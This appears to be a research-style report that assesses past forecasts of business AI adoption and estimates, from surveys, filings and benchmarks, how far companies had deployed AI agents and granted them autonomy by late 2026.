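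The way companies choose projects can produce the same pattern even if nobody lies. Suppose ten suppliers estimate the cost of a job that will cost $10 million. Their estimates are right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2 million. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about $6.9 million, so a customer that always picks the lowest will go about $3.1 million over on a typical job. IT planners as a group don't seem to understate costs routinely, since the median project in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's large dataset cost about as much as budgeted.

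Companies that sell a technology have a reason to publish high forecasts of its use. Deloitte, for example, expected RPA to become nearly universal. A seller's forecast may be inflated if it exceeds what buyers or disinterested researchers expect for the same quantity and date. But sellers sometimes know more about what is coming, so only the outcome can show whether the higher forecast was wrong.

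A survey that mostly reaches enthusiasts overstates even current use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares surveys from late 2025. In a survey of senior executives, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the workforce, while the Census Bureau's much larger survey found that only 18% of firms used it. Allen thinks the figures differ mainly because the executive survey gives much more weight to large firms, which use AI more.

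That explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's survey answers by employment, which raises the share only from 18% to 32%. Most of the remaining difference must come from how the surveys worded their questions and who answered them. Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report that they use AI.

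### Expected job cuts

In mid-2025 McKinsey asked people at organizations that use AI how it would affect their workforce over the next year, and 32% expected a reduction. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reported that in the next survey only 14% said AI had contributed to a reduction. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change in respondents does not explain the gap. The second survey began about ten months after the first, but the remaining weeks of the forecast year are very unlikely to have doubled the figure.

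Respondents also expected too many increases. In 2025, 13% thought AI would add jobs, and 8% later reported that it had. Another 43% expected little or no change, but 66% reported it. Overestimating both increases and cuts looks more like honest misjudgment of the technology's speed than an attempt to impress investors with planned savings, which would have inflated only the expected cuts. Respondents did not become more cautious afterward, since 39% now expect cuts in the coming year.

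Even the 14% may be high for businesses in general. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports Census survey answers from the winter of 2025–26, in which 2.0% said AI had reduced their employment over the previous six months and 2.3% said it had increased it. These are probably shares of the firms that use AI, because 5.4% reported a change in the previous round, when only about 5% of all firms used AI. Doubling the 2.0% to cover a full year gives 4%, less than a third of McKinsey's figure. The Census answers were similar for firms of all sizes, so the large companies in McKinsey's sample don't account for the difference.

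A person's position in a firm also affects what they expect. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Neither forecast can be checked yet.

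Businesses surveyed by S&P Global, a financial information company, expect AI to have a smaller net effect on jobs in 2026 (−2 points) than they reported for the past year (−5 points).

### Agents that were due by the end of 2026

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". His colleague Kevin Weil predicted that ChatGPT would start doing tasks for its users, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that none of this had happened outside programming. In one of his examples, OpenAI's agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a menu on a real estate website.

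One agent's clumsy performance is weak evidence about a whole year, and Newport was already skeptical of such claims. Altman's statement is also hard to score, because he said only that agents "may" arrive and gave no number of companies or amount of output. Agents did take on serious programming work in 2025, so he was right about one occupation on a generous reading. But the answers Yotzov and colleagues collected are evidence against the stricter reading, that companies' output would change materially. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, said the industry had made "overpredictions" and that this would be the decade of the agent.

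In September 2024, Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, set a more precise target of a billion agents by the end of 2025. This was more a sales goal than a forecast, and it is unclear what counts as an agent. It could be a program that a customer has set up, one running copy of that program, or a single conversation. If it means a separate program, Salesforce's 150,000 customers would have needed an average of almost 6,700 each, so the company almost certainly missed the goal by a wide margin. A few popular programs could have reached it if every conversation counts as a new agent.

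Gartner has forecast that 40% of business applications will have task-specific agents by the end of 2026. Scoring that forecast would require listing the applications, deciding what qualifies as an agent, and checking each product. Surveys of companies cannot replace that count. McKinsey's 2026 survey also reported a figure of 40%, but that was the share of respondents from large companies who said their organizations were scaling agents, not the share of applications that include one.

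Gartner's forecast of a rise from 5% to 40% in 16 months implies a growth rate k of about 1.9 per year, compared with about 0.2 for cloud services among large EU firms. Vendors can add agents to software that their customers already own, so speed alone is no reason to reject the forecast.

### The projection that was too low

In July 2024 the European Commission projected that 16.8% of EU businesses with ten or more staff would use AI by 2030. The share had already reached 20.0% in 2025, according to the Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026). The curve behind the projection gives about 10% for 2025.

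An annex to the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2024* (2024) says the calculation used an S-shaped curve that started from the 2023 share, 8.0%. The only earlier figure for AI, 7.6% in 2021, was not enough to estimate how fast AI would spread, so the Commission used the growth rate of big data analysis instead. That rate was also based on little data, since *Methodology to project Digital Decade trajectories towards 2030* (Torrecillas, Papazoglou and colleagues, 2023) lists only three surveys of big data, in 2016, 2018 and 2020.

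The forecast's published numbers fit a growth rate (k) of about 0.12 and a ceiling of 80% of firms. Between 2023 and 2025, AI spread with a k of about 0.55, more than four times as fast. The method was a simple form of reference-class forecasting, with one earlier technology as the class. The resulting k is close to those for ERP (0.09) and cloud services (0.15) in the EU as a whole, so a forecast based on either of those would also have been far too low.

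Extending AI's own trend would have produced an even worse forecast. The same kind of curve, fitted to the share of businesses using AI in 2021 (7.6%) and 2023 (8.0%), reaches only about 10% in 2030. In the main text of its report, the European Commission saw "no noticeable improvement" in the use of AI. It also estimated how long each target would take to reach if the latest annual growth continued. At AI's growth rate of 2.6% a year, the share would take about 87 years to reach the 75% target.

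The Commission made similar projections for two other technologies. The table's 2025 column is calculated from the published 2023 and 2030 figures, assuming the same 80% ceiling.

| Technology | Share of EU firms in 2023 | Projected for 2030 | Implied for 2025 | Actual share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services (more advanced types) | 38.9% | 64.4% | about 47% | 46.7% |
| Data analytics | 33.2% | 50.3% | about 38% | 39.9% |
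| AI | 8.0% | 16.8% | about 10% | 20.0% |

The projection for cloud services was almost exact, and the one for data analytics was about two points too low. (The actual figure for data analytics comes from a summary of the Commission's 2026 report by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.) The data analytics projection used the same borrowed growth rate as the AI projection, so the rate was reasonable for a technology that a third of firms already used and that changed little over the next two years.

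AI became much easier to use. Big data analysis usually requires specialists and a large store of clean data, but by 2025 an employee could start using a chatbot in minutes. The survey counts text-generating software as AI, and a firm needs to use only one AI technology to be counted as an adopter. Easier products probably caused much of the jump, which would fit Attewell's argument that a lack of know-how holds adoption back. The totals alone cannot prove that cause or show how many of these firms used agents.

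The Commission described its 2030 values as a "conservative lower bound" that assumed no new policies or investment, so a higher outcome does not contradict them. But the annex also states that less than 17% of firms "are expected" to take up AI without further action. Many readers would take that as a forecast, and as a forecast it was badly wrong within about a year.

### Firms' plans for the next six months

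US firms have done much better at predicting their own use of AI. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to be using it within six months, and Allen found that actual use at the end of June matched those plans.

The most systematic of these tests, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compares firms' expectations in the Census survey with actual use six months later. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, firms were too optimistic at first. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. By the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and slightly more than 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. A forecast of no change from the 18% using AI in late 2025 would have been about three points too low.

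Firms' next forecasts of their own AI use were, if anything, too low. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. By early October, 24.6% were using it, according to a Census figure on the consultancy Kent Applied's page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

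Comparing firms' plans with their later use of a technology is only valid if the survey question stays the same. In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. Measured use rose from about 10% of firms to about 18%. Plans recorded before the change would have seemed far too low when checked after it, even if every firm had done exactly what it intended.

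Totals can also be accurate even when individual firms don't keep to their plans. If 5% of firms planned to start using AI and didn't, while another 5% started without having planned to, the errors would cancel out. Such errors hardly matter when forecasting the whole economy, but they could mislead a software vendor counting on particular customers.

Firms can predict whether they will use AI partly because they make that decision themselves, but they have less control over what it does for them. The Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. McKinsey's respondents similarly overestimated how much AI would change their workforces.

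### What correction does the record justify?

Halving every predicted change, on the assumption that everything happens more slowly than forecasters expect, would improve some forecasts but not others. It would lower the figure for job cuts in McKinsey's survey from 32% to 16%, close to the actual 14%. It would make the Commission's projection for 2030 less accurate, lowering it from 16.8% to 12.4% when the actual share reached 20.0% five years early. The Census working paper gives an expected share of 22% for the US firms that went from 18% to just over 21%. Halving the predicted change would lower that to 20%, which is off by about as much in the other direction.

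These cases can't give a general success rate because there are too few of them and too many concern AI in the same three years. People are also more likely to check a famous prediction than a dull one. But the cases are enough to reject a rule that always adjusts forecasts in the same direction.

The record suggests using firms' plans to adopt a technology in the next six to twelve months almost unadjusted as forecasts, with a margin of two or three percentage points either way. This applies only to large, representative surveys of established plans, since the 2023 plans were too high. Expectations about a technology's effect on jobs or profits deserve a larger discount. In McKinsey's surveys, the share reporting cuts was 44% of the share that had expected them. Applying that ratio to the 39% who now expect cuts gives about 17%, but one pair of surveys is only a rough guide. Sellers' predictions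 that lack a number or a clear unit are better left out.

For forecasts several years ahead, widening the range is more useful than lowering the central estimate. A technology that 8% of firms use, with a ceiling of 80%, would reach about 10% after seven years at the rate AI spread in the EU from 2021 to 2023, 17% at the rate borrowed from big data, and 67% at the EU's AI rate from 2023 to 2025. The fastest rate may not last seven years, so 67% is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. Still, AI adoption in the EU went from the slowest of these rates to the fastest within two years, and a forecaster who had only lowered the central estimate would have ruled that out.

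How much to correct a forecast, and in which direction, also depends on the stage of adoption. Over roughly the same period, EU firms adopted AI much faster than the Commission had projected, while AI changed employment less than McKinsey's respondents had expected. Companies could likewise buy agents sooner than past rollouts suggest but take longer to let them make decisions without approval.

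## How far have companies got with agents by late 2026?

Official surveys give the most reliable figures on business use of AI, but their headline numbers cover AI of any kind, from image recognition to chatbots. Evidence about agents comes from smaller, less representative samples, and for agents that make decisions on their own, it comes from a few hundred volunteers.

### AI of any kind

According to Kent Applied, the share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025, when the Census Bureau first used the current form of its question, to 24.6% in early October 2026. The growth rate k over those eleven months was about 0.5, more than three times the rate for cloud services in the EU.

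Large firms are further ahead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive surveys at a time to smooth out noise. By October, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, up from around 30% in February. Among firms with 20 to 49 employees, the share was 23.8%, 17 percentage points lower. In 2012, when a similar share of all EU firms used ERP, the gap between large and small firms was 50 points. The two surveys come from different continents, but a difference this big suggests that small firms find it much easier to start using AI than ERP.

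Later figures may not be comparable with this series. On October 19 the Census Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", to comply with an executive order. The question includes an explanation that this used to be called AI, but a business that uses a chatbot for a task such as writing advertisements may still hesitate to call it superintelligence.

A firm also counts as using AI if it does so in just one part of the business. Last winter the Census Bureau asked extra questions about 15 business functions, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyzes the answers. Of the 18% of firms that used AI then, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. The most common was sales and marketing (52% of these firms), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). So about 9% of all firms used AI in sales and marketing. Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it only helped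 people with their tasks.

Only 2% reported that AI had reduced employment. Tabarrok notes that 2.6% gave this answer two years earlier, when about 5% of firms used AI. If both figures are shares of AI users, as seems likely, the share of all firms reporting cuts nearly tripled, from about 0.13% to 0.36%, even though the share among AI users fell slightly.

Adoption can also be widespread while use is light. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives, 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week.

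Company filings are stricter evidence because the law forbids misleading investors in them. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade what large US companies wrote about AI in their annual reports to the securities regulator. In 2025, 11% of the companies had AI embedded across their business, and another 10% used it in production and expected financial results from it. These top two grades together covered 5% of companies in 2022. Technology companies account for much of the 2025 total. Of the 76 in the sample, 62% reached the top two grades, which implies that only about 14% of the other companies did. The grades reflect what companies thought worth telling investors, so a company that sells AI products would score highly, while one that uses an agent to pay invoices might not mention it.

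### Europe's jump and the fitted curve

The EU figures go back further than the current US series. In the table, the 2021 and 2025 shares come from data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, and the other two come from European Newsroom (2025), which reported Eurostat's results. The log-odds and k are calculated from these shares.

| Year | Share of EU firms using AI | Log-odds | k since the previous figure |
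|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.7% | −2.48 | |
| 2023 | 8.1% | −2.43 | 0.03 |
| 2024 | 13.5% | −1.86 | 0.57 |
| 2025 | 20.0% | −1.39 | 0.47 |

From 2023 to 2025 k averaged 0.52, about nineteen times its value over the previous two years. (It is slightly below the 0.55 given earlier because this calculation lets adoption rise to 100% of firms instead of 80%.)

A logistic (S-shaped) curve through the 2021 and 2023 figures reaches half of EU firms in about 2111, while one through the 2023 and 2025 figures reaches half before 2028. A curve through 2021 and 2025 reaches half in 2030, but it gives 12.6% for 2023, when the true figure was 8.1%. The growth rate, k, changed too much for a single logistic curve to describe all four years.

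One remedy is to treat the figures as covering two technologies. If the 8.1% of firms using AI in 2023 mostly had older kinds, and every firm that adopted AI later did so for generative AI, then generative AI reached 5.9% of the remaining firms in 2024 and 12.9% in 2025, a k of nearly 0.9. But k for all AI use fell from 0.57 to 0.47. If it keeps falling by 0.1 a year, adoption will stop rising in 2029, at about 38% of firms. Four figures are too few to choose between these readings.

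In late 2025, the share of firms using AI was similar in the EU (20%) and the US (about 17%), but the figures are hard to compare because the surveys use different questions. Eurostat lists eight AI technologies, while the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) estimated that about 34% of US firms would have reported using AI for any purpose in early 2025 if the ratio of all AI use to use in production were the same as in Europe. When the Census Bureau introduced a broader question that November, only half that share reported using AI. Some of the difference may come from firms that forget a use of AI unless it is listed in the survey.

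### What counts as scaling an agent

In May and June 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for McKinsey. Of the 595 at organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organization was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among the 1,035 at smaller organizations, the share was flat at 22%. McKinsey has only these two comparable readings for agents, so any curve drawn through them could mislead as badly as the EU's first two readings did for AI.

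An organization counted as scaling agents if the respondent judged that it had moved past experimenting and piloting in at least one business function. There was no minimum number of agents, users or transactions. McKinsey defined agents as AI systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. The manufacturer with the invoice agent would qualify once it began extending the agent beyond its twenty trial suppliers, even if a clerk still approved every payment. A manager who had heard that a rollout was under way could give the same answer as one whose department relied on agents every day. Scaling can therefore mean anything from just past a pilot to regular use, and it doesn't measure how often agents decide alone.

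The increase at large organizations is probably too big to be due to chance, although the respondents were not a random sample. Most of it seems to come from organizations that were already trying agents. The share with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%, while the share experimenting or piloting fell from 43% to 33%. The growth rate k is about 0.7, roughly twice the rate for companies with more than ten RPA robots.

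Few organizations were scaling agents in any one function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists some of McKinsey's figures for the whole sample: 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The shares for all eleven functions add up to 84%. If about 29% of organizations were scaling agents somewhere, as the figures for large and small organizations imply, those organizations were doing so in an average of about three functions each.

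Small changes in wording matter here too. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said they were scaling "software coding agents", twice the share that reported scaling agents in software engineering. Some respondents may not think of a coding tool as an AI agent, and others may use one outside the engineering department. A forecaster could take either 10% or 20% from the same survey as the current level of adoption for the same kind of work.

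There is little evidence yet that scaling changes a company's finances. The share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit stayed at 37%. That figure covers all AI, and the benefits of agents may arrive later, but a 40% scaling rate doesn't mean that 40% of large companies have reorganized around agents. Company filings support this conclusion, with 21% of S&P 500 companies in the top two grades for any AI in 2025.

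### How much do agents decide alone?

The most detailed fieldwork on working agents is about a year old. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 surveyed agents that were in production or a pilot. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, a conference, a meetup, an online course and social media, so the sample leans toward enthusiasts.

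Pan and colleagues report that, of the 60 agents with data, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. With so few agents, the margin of error on the 68% is about 12 percentage points. They also report that 74% of agents relied on people to check their output, but only 31 respondents answered that question, so the figure represents about 23 agents.

Counting steps is an imperfect way to measure autonomy. An invoice agent might take three steps to read a bill, match it to an order and pay it without anyone's approval. Another might search fifty documents before asking a clerk what to do. The second works alone for longer, but the first has far more authority.

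In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, people had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helped clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed the medical need, then identified risks. It completed each task by itself but never departed from that order. Another agent diagnosed faults in live computer systems, and engineers carried out its recommendations. Only one of the 20 explored freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

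Some teams had begun to review by exception. A second AI model scored the agent's answers and sent doubtful ones to experts, while people checked a random sample of the rest. This is close to the last stage of adoption, because many answers can be used without a person checking them. The method depends on the second model detecting errors and on the sample being large enough to reveal those it misses.

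Companies that give agents little autonomy now may give them more later. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 138 conference talks from September 2024 to September 2025. Speakers described early agents that were slow or made things up, and said that companies increasingly started with simple tasks and gave an agent more freedom as it proved reliable. Conference speakers tend to present projects that went well, so their accounts may reflect good practice more than common practice. Pan and colleagues suggest that companies could also keep human review for the long term, as a deliberate part of the design. Their interviews can't show whether low autonomy will last, and the models that teams named, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, are now well out of date.

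### Did trust really fall in a month?

Newer figures come from VentureBeat, a technology news site that surveys its readers and a panel. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports that 56% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents either let some agents change live systems without human review or were building toward this within a year. That was down from 75% a month earlier, in July. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42% over the same period.

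The August survey had 140 respondents, and 16% of them worked at organizations without autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. If July's group was about the same size, chance alone would rarely produce a drop of 19 percentage points, but the true drop could be between about 7 and 31 points.

The change in who answered should have raised the figure rather than lowered it. People with the final say over AI purchases grew from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August, and they were more willing than others to dispense with review. Among these buyers, the share willing to do so fell from 88% to 61%. With July's mix of respondents, August's overall figure would have been about 55%, slightly lower than the one reported.

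The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as industry, company size or experience with agents. They were separate sets of volunteers, so the surveys can't show whether any particular company changed its mind. The headline figure also combines companies that already allowed such changes with those that only planned to. Companies can drop plans quickly, but it would be surprising if nearly a fifth of them withdrew permissions or canceled engineering work within a month. Attitudes may have shifted, but the size of the drop is too uncertain to use as a trend. The average of the two surveys, about 65%, is a better estimate of how many of these organizations allowed or planned such changes in mid-2026.

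In August, 32% of the organizations surveyed already let agents decide alone, which is the more useful number for forecasting the adoption of such agents. Given the sample size, the true share among similar organizations could be anywhere from 24% to 40%. They allowed this only for particular low-risk agents or changes. The figure counts companies equally whether they let an agent correct a spelling mistake on their website or rewrite their payment system.

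Respondents had reasons for caution. Of those whose organizations tested agents and other AI features before release, 61% said at least one had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers in the past year. This is a share of organizations, not releases, so it includes a company with one such failure in a thousand releases.

### Coding, customer service, finance and hiring

The overall figures don't show the large differences between kinds of work. The table gives a judgment of how far companies that use agents have typically got in each. There is good evidence for coding but little for hiring.

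| Function | Typical stage | Deciding without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and changes to live systems | Regular use | A minority of companies, for low-risk changes |
| Customer service | Pilots and regular use | Conversation and routine answers, with limits on actions |
| Finance and payments | Mostly pilots | Little sign of it |
| Hiring | Mostly pilots | Little sign of it |

Coding is the only function where outsiders can count traces of adoption. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for signs such as instruction files for an agent or an agent's name on a change. It estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had used coding agents by February 21, 2026, with rapid growth since March 2025. Newer projects were more likely to use agents, but apart from that, use varied little with a project's size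 or maturity.

The true share could be higher, since programmers can turn the traces off. But a project counts even if agents wrote only one change, and many GitHub projects don't belong to companies. McKinsey's figures, which show 31% of large organizations scaling coding agents, are more useful for a business forecast. The traces also reveal little about how people approve agents' work. Some programmers confirm each action an agent takes. Others give it a bug report and receive a pull request, a finished change that a person can inspect before it joins the main program. An agent can work alone for hours on a pull request without making the decision to release it.

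Programmers can check an agent's work quickly, which helps explain why coding is ahead. As Pan and colleagues point out, a program either compiles and passes its tests or it doesn't. The team whose agent helped clinicians with insurance approvals had no such test, and learned of some mistakes only after they had caused financial losses or delays for patients. Automated tests let programmers correct many errors within minutes, although the failures reported to VentureBeat show that they can miss serious faults.

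Customer service is different because an agent often has to reply before anyone could approve its words, and in that narrow sense it already acts without approval. Two of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, for example, ran voice agents that talked at the speed of human conversation. Companies limited the harm an agent serving outside users could do by restricting which documents it could consult, fixing its sequence of actions and requiring a person's approval at critical steps. An agent might explain the refund policy to a customer by itself but need an employee to approve the refund.

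Many smaller companies use some AI for customer service. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports an EU survey in which 42% of small, medium and mid-sized companies used AI or software that helps to manage staff. Of these, 47% used it for customer service and client relations, or about 20% of all the companies surveyed. Most users described their use as limited and experimental. The survey covers simple chatbots and scheduling programs as well as agents, so the share of companies with an agent that can change a customer's account will be well below 20%.

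Figures on agents in the finance industry are easily confused with figures on agents that do finance work. Of 69 agents in the study by Pan and colleagues, 44% served finance and banking, but a bank's agent may write code or answer staff questions rather than handle payments. According to the St. Louis Fed, 23% of EU firms that use AI use it for accounting and financial control. That is 3% to 5% of all firms, depending on whether the 2024 or the 2025 adoption rate applies. This share includes firms whose AI only reads documents or spots unusual entries, so the share with agents that pay invoices must be smaller.

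Hiring is the hardest of the four to place, because surveys usually group it with payroll questions and training under human resources. McKinsey's figures for scaling agents in human resources fall between the 3% for manufacturing and the 10% for software engineering. An agent that answers questions about holiday allowances would count toward those figures, even though it plays no part in hiring. In the EU survey, 36% of companies using AI or staff-management software used it to monitor performance and productivity, and 30% used it for logistics, planning and scheduling. Only 2% fully automated decisions. VentureBeat's figure is much higher, at 32%, but it asked companies that already had autonomous agents whether they allowed any unreviewed changes. A company can allow some without fully automating decisions about its staff.

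## What could make agents spread faster than earlier systems?

ERP and RPA spread slowly partly because companies had to merge records, connect programs and change how people worked. Most companies still give agents little authority over payments or hiring, but agents could gain it sooner if they avoid some of this work. Five differences from the earlier systems might help. Agents can use existing software much as a person does and do some of the integration themselves. They often come inside products that companies already own, and they improve while companies are installing them. New firms can also build themselves around agents and take customers from firms that are slow to change.

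### Using software as a person does

An ERP system needs shared records, and most links between programs need custom code. An agent can instead open the screens a clerk uses and follow the clerk's written instructions. The manufacturer that handles invoices differently in Germany, Spain and Poland needed three RPA scripts. With an agent, it may need only three pages of instructions, which staff who can't program could write.

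RPA vendors also promised to automate work without replacing old systems. Their software worked in pilots, but at scale companies struggled when screens changed or unforeseen cases came up. Agents should handle both better. An agent can find the invoice total after an update has moved or renamed the field, and it can read a supplier's letter explaining why a delivery was short.

Until recently, agents were poor at operating software through its screens. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents 240 real freelance projects. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed two of them (0.8%) by working through screens and four (1.7%) by typing commands. These counts are too small to show a real difference between the two methods, but both results were poor. Agents have improved quickly since then. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model released in November 2026, reports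 a score of 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use.

On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the same model scored 51.4%, and the best model listed, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 53.9%. The two tests may not be equally hard, but the scores suggest that operating the screens is no longer the main difficulty. The previous version of Fable scored only 31.4% on AutomationBench, so the weakness in workflows may not last long either.

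A bigger problem for this argument is that companies most often blamed fragmented processes, not screens, for holding back RPA. A company that gives an agent three sets of instructions still has three procedures to test and keep up to date. An agent may also guess where a script would have stopped, which makes some mistakes harder to notice.

The RPA record can be used to test whether agents scale more easily. At most 15% to 25% of the organizations that had started with RPA in 2017 had more than 50 robots or automations three or four years later. A survey could follow companies from their first agent and count the processes that agents regularly handle. If half of the companies had more than 50 such processes after three years, agents would clearly have scaled more easily than RPA did.

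### Doing the integration work

Much of integration is computer work, such as converting records, writing and testing connections between systems, and working out what undocumented old code does. Agents are good at programming, so they could reduce the cost of installing other software, including other agents.

Good measurements of the savings are scarce. Bain & Company reports that companies have used AI in ERP migrations to automate testing, code repair and documentation, but gives no figure for time or money saved. It also says that more than 80% of ERP transformations still miss their goals for budget, time and value, but doesn't make clear whether a project must miss one or all three to be counted.

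The most impressive examples involve code. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the new models helped the company's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". Accounts of the launch of an earlier model, Fable 5, describe a migration of 50 million lines of code at the payments company Stripe that took a day instead of two months. Code suits agents unusually well because tests can quickly show whether the new version behaves like the old one. Tests can't settle other questions, such as what two sales departments should count as a customer.

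The best evidence from customers is about building software, not migrating it. In the McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. The share was 41% in technology and 36% in financial institutions, but 19% in insurance and 17% in the public and social sector. Only 40 people from insurance answered, so the true figure there could easily be ten points higher or lower. The question went only to organizations that regularly use AI, so the share of all organizations is closer to 28%.

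Forgoing one feature was enough to be counted, so a company that built a small reporting tool would count the same as one that replaced its claims system. The answers also don't show whether the homemade software worked or what it costs to maintain. A company that builds its own program has to pay for every repair itself, whereas a supplier can spread that cost over thousands of customers. Still, so many companies probably would not have tried building their own software if agents had not made programming much cheaper. Counts of purchased software will also miss some agents, because their users never bought them.

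Cheaper programming lowers the total cost of a rollout only in proportion to programming's share of it. If an ERP migration costs $10 million, with $4 million going to code, testing and documentation, agents that cut that part by 75% would reduce the total by 30%, to $7 million. Even if agents did that work for free, the company would still pay $6 million for training, redesigning processes and settling who may approve what. The schedule may shrink even less. If managers need a year to agree on a shared purchasing process, having the code ready in a month doesn't bring the launch forward.

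To measure how much agents save, researchers would need records of similar migrations done with and without them, including budgets set before the work began. The records should continue until the company performs at least as well as it did before the switch. Otherwise, a project that saved $3 million on code but lost more than that in missed orders would look like a success.

### Arriving in software that companies already own

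A vendor can add an agent to an accounting program in a routine update. The customer doesn't need to choose a new supplier or set up new logins, and the agent already has access to the records in that program. Bain & Company says that the leading business platforms now include agents, and that 78% of the IT leaders it surveyed expect agents to replace or add to at least some ERP functions within three years. But it also says that many of the products are narrow and at an early stage, and that many companies are stuck in pilots.

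Agents can also enter a company through its employees. In *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026*, KPMG asks business leaders how they are dealing with the gap in quality between the tools they give employees and the tools anyone can get. KPMG does not measure the gap there, but wherever one exists, employees have a reason to use their own accounts. A company may then have many experienced users before it approves any projects.

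This route has spread AI to individuals faster than it has changed companies. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 47% of respondents' organizations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, and about 20% were doing the same with agents. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, although people are poor judges of their own productivity. Fewer than half as many saw AI contribute anything to their organization's profit.

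An employee can use a private account to check an invoice, but can't use it to pay the invoice with company money unless the company connects the account to its payment system. Programmers are a partial exception because they can often let an agent change code on their own computers without asking anyone, which may be another reason coding is ahead of finance. For consequential functions, both routes are likely to widen the assimilation gap, because they make agents easier to acquire without making managers more willing to let them make decisions.

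Vendors could use their own records to settle much of the argument over whether building agents into existing software shortens adoption. For an agent in accounting software, they could measure the share of customers for whom it completed at least one payment last month without a person's approval. If that share rises soon after the update that adds the agent, building it in does shorten adoption. If 80% of customers have the agent but only 2% let it pay anything, only the first stage of adoption has sped up.

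### Improvement during the rollout

The Remote Labor Index is one of the clearest records of how quickly agents have improved. Its 240 projects cover work such as product design, architecture, video and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues obtained most of them from freelancers, who supplied the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean cost was $633.

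An agent receives the brief and files and tries to complete the project. Three human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's work and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score is the share of projects for which at least two say yes. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or 99 of 240 projects, while the same table lists Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21% each. With that many projects, chance could move the 41.3% by about six percentage points either way, much less than the 25.5-point rise from Fable 5.

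Some of the improvement in agents' scores up to mid-2026 came from better test conditions rather than better models. The Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized the work and sent it back for revision. Companies could provide the same conditions, so the distinction matters little to them.

Higher success rates make agents worth trying on cheaper jobs. Suppose a client gives each project to an agent first and hires a freelancer if the agent fails. If an attempt costs a and succeeds with probability s, this saves money on average only when the freelancer's price is above a / s. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If an attempt costs the full $150, trying the agent first saves money on jobs above about $950 at a success rate of 15.8%, and on jobs above about $360 at a rate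 of 41.3%. The calculation leaves out delays and the cost of checking the work.

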